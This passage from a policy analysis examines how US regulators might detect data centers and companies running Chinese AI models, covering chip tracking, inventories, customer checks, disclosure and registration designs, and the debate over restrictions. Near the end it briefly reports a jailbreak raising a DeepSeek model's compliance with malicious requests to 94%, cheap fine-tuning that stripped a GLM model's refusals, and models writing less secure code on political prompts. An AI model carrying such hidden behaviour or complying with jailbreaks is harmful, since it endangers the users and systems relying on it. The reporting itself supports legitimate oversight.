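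The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the added feature could give attackers a new way into the chips.

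The March version covers only chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to the three example customers, whose servers are in the United States. Location checks could help with attestation abroad by showing which country a signed report came from, but they wouldn't help identify the model.

### Proving that no other model ran

So far, each method can prove that a declared model ran. A regulator enforcing a ban would want to know that no Chinese model ran anywhere in the building, which is a much bigger claim:

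- **Presence:** at least one chip had loaded model M at a particular time.
- **Absence:** every chip on the site loaded only approved models or other approved software, at all times.

One signed report is enough to prove the first claim, but no number of valid reports can prove the second if the regulator doesn't know how many chips there are. The 10 MW building described earlier could hold about 11,400 GPUs. Eight unlisted GPUs would make up 0.07% of that total and draw about 0.1% of the building's power, too little to notice at the meter. If they had enough memory, they could serve Hy4 to hundreds of users at once.

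Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation. Song notes that such a proof shows the provider has a correct record of the calculation, but is "not about which GPU executed what". The domestic host could prove that thousands of answers came from an American model while other servers ran Hy4.

The regulator would therefore need a complete inventory, probably starting with chip makers' sales records and tracking every resale, repair and disposal, and someone would have to compare it with the machines in the building. The March version of the Chip Security Act allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" for exported chips, but Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move chips out first.

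The inventory also has to account for what the chips run over time. A listed server could report an approved model at noon and restart with Hy4 an hour later. The regulator could request new reports at random times and treat a missing report as a failed check. If the server ran Hy4 10% of the time, 29 such checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Power readings could also help, since a server reported as switched off shouldn't draw several kilowatts.

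Every customer would have to take part, including those that don't run AI models. A company that rents GPUs to simulate weather would have to run approved software and send reports, because otherwise the regulator couldn't rule out that its servers were running Qwen. Older chips without confidential computing couldn't produce such reports, so the operator would have to remove them or let inspectors examine them directly.

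A narrower claim is much easier to prove. A government contractor may only need to show that one endpoint never uses a Chinese model. If the endpoint's private key exists only inside protected machines, and the approved software on those machines can't load other weights or pass requests to another server, the agency can check the claim whenever it connects, without knowing what else the data center runs.

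## Adding the model to customer checks: designs, costs and objections

Almost every test of a model works better when the tester knows which model to look for. A regulator could require companies to name the model, perhaps as part of the identity checks that some governments want cloud providers to make. Such checks come from banking, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how to apply them to computing.

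### What an identity check finds

American banks must verify who their customers are and who owns them, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing:

1. The provider adds up each customer's operations from the chip-hours on its bills.
2. Before a customer reaches a set threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it.
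3. The provider checks this information against government registries and sanctions lists.
4. It asks for a general description of what the computing is for, and watches for use that doesn't fit.
5. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include board members with ties to a country of concern, logins from that country, and large flows of data to or from it.

Even if an operator did all of this perfectly, the domestic host would pass every step and the operator still wouldn't know that the model is Chinese. The host's owners and directors are American, its engineers log in from Texas, and its income comes from American users. It downloaded Hy4 from Hugging Face and sends nothing to China. When the operator asks about its purpose, it answers truthfully that it serves a language model to paying customers.

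Egan and Heim wanted to know who was training the most powerful models and explicitly set inference aside, so they weren't trying to find hosts like this one. They suggested a threshold near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the domestic host's eight-GPU server costs about $210,000 a year, and the host would need almost 240 years to spend that much.

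The high threshold was also meant to keep the scheme cheap. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expected a cloud version to cost far less because it would apply to only a few customers and a few large providers. A scheme that covered everyone who serves a model would lose that advantage.

### The threshold dilemma

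Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen shows how little computing a large deployment may need. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Qwen on US-based servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

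Suppose each exchange takes 1,000 tokens of answers and each summary takes 500. The total would be 205 million tokens a day, or about 2,400 per second on average. The example server from earlier could produce at most 20,000 tokens per second with Hy4, which is probably larger than Airbnb's models. Even if every support case were 10,000 tokens long, the server could read a day's cases in about 2.3 hours. Real servers are slower and demand has peaks, but one or two servers might still handle all of Airbnb's reported traffic. Two would have 4% of the computing power at which the November 2026 chip rule begins to apply.

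A threshold high enough to exempt small firms could therefore also exempt a well-known company. Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 customers who serve language models, of whom 900 rent one server each, 90 rent ten each, and 10 rent 500 each. In each group, 30% run Chinese models.

| Who must name their model | Customers who report | Share of servers covered | Hosts of Chinese models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
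| Everyone | 1,000 | 100% | 0 of 300 |
| Customers with more than one server | 100 | 87% | 270 of 300 |
| Customers with more than 50 servers | 10 | 74% | 297 of 300 |

A regulator that checked only ten customers could account for most of the computing that goes to Chinese models, but it would miss nearly all the companies that depend on a flawed model.

Customers can also split their orders to stay below a threshold. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected splitting orders to be difficult in AI, because developers prefer to train on one large cluster with fast connections. They also expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold.

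Neither expectation holds for inference. Each server can answer its own users without talking to the others, so a host could rent 30 servers from each of two clouds almost as easily as 60 from one. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could share information to catch customers who split their rentals this way, but that competition law might prevent this without official guidance.

A regulator could instead set the threshold by spending. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. At $3 per GPU-hour, $5,000 would rent an eight-GPU server for less than nine days. DoorDash could evidently list its models in that much detail, but a start-up with five employees might not keep the records to do so.

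### Five ways to ask for the model

The five designs below differ mainly in who has to speak up. The table assumes that everyone tells the truth.

| Addition | Who reports to whom | Domestic host | Chinese-owned customer | Domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model declaration | Large cloud customers to their operator or a regulator | Revealed if large enough | Revealed if large enough, with its model | Declares its own model |
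| Records on request | Any company to a regulator that asks | Revealed if asked | Revealed if asked | Shows its own model |
| Public disclosure | Users of Chinese models to the public | Revealed | Revealed if the rule covers foreign-owned firms | Has nothing to disclose |
| Service registration | Providers of public AI services to a regulator | Revealed | Revealed only if it serves the public | Registers its own model |
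| Audit or attestation | Large customers to an auditor or regulator | Verified if large enough | Verified if large enough | Verified if large enough |

### Declarations and records

A model declaration would add one line to the description of purpose that Egan and Heim already propose. The customer would name the model it runs, the model's developer, and the model it was built from. Asking for names works better than asking whether the model is Chinese, because companies could honestly disagree about how to classify a heavily retrained model like Cursor's Composer 2. The regulator could also use the names for other purposes, such as finding everyone who runs a model with a newly discovered flaw.

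The operator usually can't check the answer. Allison and Triolo raised the same problem with the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have made providers rely on customers for details about their training runs (*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024). The penalty for lying therefore matters a great deal. Knowingly making a false statement to the US government can bring up to five years in prison. But if the declaration went only to the cloud operator, a lie might be just a breach of contract, so a law would have to specify the penalty.

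A company that cares only about money will lie unless:

fine > gain from lying ÷ chance of getting caught

Suppose a domestic host expects to lose $1 million in business if it declares a Chinese model, and regulators catch 5% of false declarations. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter the host from lying. Testing public endpoints could raise the chance of detection cheaply, but it wouldn't help with private deployments.

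Regulators also have to show that they will use the penalty. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

Customers may object that their choice of model is a trade secret. A declaration reveals much less than a search of their files, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out servers and also sell access to models, so they would learn which models their competitors use. Customers could avoid this by sending the declaration directly to the regulator and giving the operator only a receipt.

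A harder problem is that the duty applies only to cloud customers. A company that buys a server and runs it in its own building has no cloud operator to report to. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme might eventually cover computing that companies own and use themselves, but the government would first have to find those companies.

Under the second design, every company would keep a list of its models and hand it over only when a regulator had a reason to ask. The requirement would cover private servers as well as rented ones. TechRepublic advises companies to record each model's source, version, license, file hashes, hosting location and owner, and to include fine-tuned versions. Many firms would want such a list anyway, to know what to replace if someone finds a flaw. Falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

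The House investigation shows that this can work. The committees requested documents and briefings, and learned about Airbnb's support assistant and DoorDash's 25 model families without measuring any chips. But they needed seven months to examine three companies, and they had to know whom to ask. For example, Cursor's use of Kimi was already public when they wrote to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, in April. A bank that had never disclosed that it used Qwen might not have received a letter.

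### Public disclosure and bills of materials

Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

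Such a rule would reveal the domestic host regardless of how many servers it rents. The duty would apply to the company, so moving the servers to another cloud, a private building or Canada wouldn't change it. The public would learn which company uses the model but not where its chips are. That may be enough for a regulator concerned about dependence or flawed models.

The usefulness of a notice would depend on how much detail the rule required. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones, which is consistent with the 80,000 daily exchanges. A website notice reading "we use some open-source models from China" would give the public very little information, while one listing each model and its purpose would be much more useful. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that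 deceive consumers, so a false notice could lead to an investigation and a court order.

Because a company can disclose only what it knows, the House committees also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models used in a product, which each supplier would pass on to its customers. Cursor, for example, would name Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Composer 2. A bank that bought Cursor's software would receive that information with the product and could include it in its own records.

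A bill of materials fails if one supplier leaves out a model, since everyone further down the chain repeats the omission. This could easily happen by accident, because most models on Hugging Face don't list a parent. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees also want a standard for establishing where models come from. Such a standard could require suppliers to compare their weights with those of known models before signing the bill of materials. This would add a cost for small developers, though comparing two sets of weights costs little compared with training a model.

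### Registration in China

China's regulator can learn a model's name from a registry of public AI services rather than from the data center running it. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of any service capable of influencing public opinion and file the results with the authorities before launching it.

Apps that call a model someone else has registered can register through a simpler procedure at a local office. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had listed 302 services and local offices had registered another 105 apps or features. The local registrations connect brands that consumers recognize to the models behind them, information that Cursor's customers lacked in March 2026.

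If the United States copied this part of the system, a company with one server would have the same duty as one with 500, so registration would largely avoid the threshold dilemma. Officials could find violators by comparing the registry with listings in app stores and on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Chinese authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. An American law could impose fines or let companies correct mistakes first.

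The exemption for internal use could cover some of a company's models and not others. Airbnb's assistant would probably count as a public service because guests talk to it, but the company's case summaries might not if only Airbnb's staff read them.

China's purpose is also different. Its security assessment covers what a model will say about politics, and a service can't launch until the authorities accept the assessment. Few American companies would agree to that kind of prior approval. A registry that only collects model names wouldn't need prior approval, and a company that knew which model it was using could complete the form in minutes.

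### Audits above a threshold

The most reliable addition is to verify which model customers say they are running. An auditor could inspect the files on a sample of servers, or the server could send a signed hash of the weights it has loaded. This is the only one of the five designs that could detect the domestic developer secretly replacing its own model with Hy4. Forging a signed hash is also much harder than writing a false name on a form.

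Auditing customers would take a lot of staff. Tan proposes audits for customers whose computing exceeds a threshold, but also cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing its rules on physical chips. As a rough comparison, Egan and Heim report that FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. If two inspectors needed a week for each audit, 350 people could do about 8,400 a year. Each audit would cost roughly $27,000, an eighth of what the domestic host pays to rent its server for a year.

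Audits make sense for the hypothetical cloud's ten largest customers, which would each pay about $105 million a year. A regulator would do better to audit the 900 smallest at random or when it has a lead. Signed hashes cost less per check, but customers would need suitable chips and approved software.

Strict customer checks also give cloud customers a reason to leave. A host in Canada can serve American users with a delay most of them wouldn't notice. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with lighter rules. Tan adds that the cost of vetting customers could lead data centers in other countries to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, which would leave US regulators with less influence over them.

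Extending the checks abroad could also provoke opposition there. Allison and Triolo describe a report to the French president in which AI experts warned that American plans for cloud reporting threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce US dominance. Those experts would probably object more strongly to a demand for the names of the models that French companies run. Disclosure and registration are easier to defend, because they apply to companies that do business with Americans and don't require a French data center to report on its French customers.

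### The case for watching Chinese models

Whether these measures are worth their cost depends on how much a model's origin matters. The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can copy, alter and rename them. They also say that Chinese models reflect their developers' priorities and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

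CAISI, the AI testing center within the US standards agency NIST, evaluated several DeepSeek models. TechRepublic reports that the tests also found that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. These results apply only to the versions tested.

Zhipu's GLM models are popular with American companies. More recently, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST said the company's newest model was more capable of cyberattacks than any other open-weight model released so far. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and that further training costing an estimated $4,400 reduced this to between 3% and 6%.

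The committees also worry about dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash said it might need up to six months to replace one that is built into a larger system, though it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. New licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. These changes could leave a company with a higher bill or an aging model, though they wouldn't disable a model it had already downloaded.

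### The case against broad restrictions

Many American technology companies see cheap open-weight models as a benefit. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed an open letter on July 24, 2026, which argued that downloadable models support research and competition and give companies more control over their data. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the signatories also thought restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. If a rule made American open models harder to publish, developers in other countries might choose Qwen instead.

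Nearly 200 start-ups and other firms, including the investor Y Combinator and the email company Proton, warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of American start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The price gap makes failures plausible among companies with thin margins, although some could switch to American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection AI's Beam.

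Anthropic didn't sign the industry letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on July 27 that the company opposed a blanket ban. He wanted to keep lower-risk open models available and strengthen evaluations for any system that could cause serious harm. He also called for tighter chip controls and action against companies that extract the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Chinese ones and Nvidia sells the chips that run both.

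Not all objections to a ban apply to disclosure, since a start-up that has to name its model can keep using it. But the administration's plan is meant to embarrass companies into switching models, and it might act as a partial ban on firms that sell to cautious customers. A registry that only officials could read would do less of this harm and still let regulators see which companies use which models.

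### Origin, capability or use

Amodei's position implies that country of origin is the wrong basis for regulators to use when sorting models. TechRepublic similarly argues that a company's risk depends on where the model runs, what data leaves the company and what software comes with the weights, as well as on the model's origin.

Much of the security evidence supports this view. A model that obeys malicious instructions is dangerous in a bank's software whether it comes from China or the United States, and testers can measure the weakness directly. Zhipu's model is worrying because of what it can do, and an American open-weight model with the same skills would help attackers just as much. A list of American hosts also wouldn't reveal most attackers, because they can download the weights and run them privately. Knowing which American companies use Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Qwen,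 would not have helped the South Korean banks whose breaches the House report describes. The attacker in those breaches reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A model's origin matters more for risks that tests may miss. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary evaluation wouldn't include such prompts unless the testers already suspected a problem. If a developer hid a harmful behavior, knowing who trained the model might be the only warning. Origin also matters, by definition, when the concern is dependence on foreign suppliers.

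How a model is used may matter more than its origin or capability. Officials have much more reason to know about a Qwen model that helps control a power grid than about the same model writing restaurant descriptions. A rule for hospitals, banks and utilities could require them to keep model records regardless of how many servers they use. This would avoid much of the dilemma over where to set a threshold and spare most start-ups, though it would miss companies like Airbnb.

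### Where Washington stood in December 2026

The federal government has so far restricted its own use of Chinese models but not their use by private companies. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The government has also had trouble keeping track of the models it uses. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

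Congress has several broader proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) also describes Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defense bill, which would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House, so the ban now depends on whether that text keeps it and becomes law.

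Other members of Congress would rather compete with Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' 12 recommendations include both an American open-weight program and limits on Chinese models in federal contracts and critical infrastructure. Moolenaar welcomed the administration's disclosure idea, but neither Congress nor the administration had required disclosure.

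Section 1651 would pose the hardest identification problem of these proposals because it covers models that developers derive from a restricted model by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Comparing weights doesn't reliably reveal distillation, so the Defense Department would have to rely on the developer's records of its training data. An honest contractor who bought the model from someone else would need to get those records with it.
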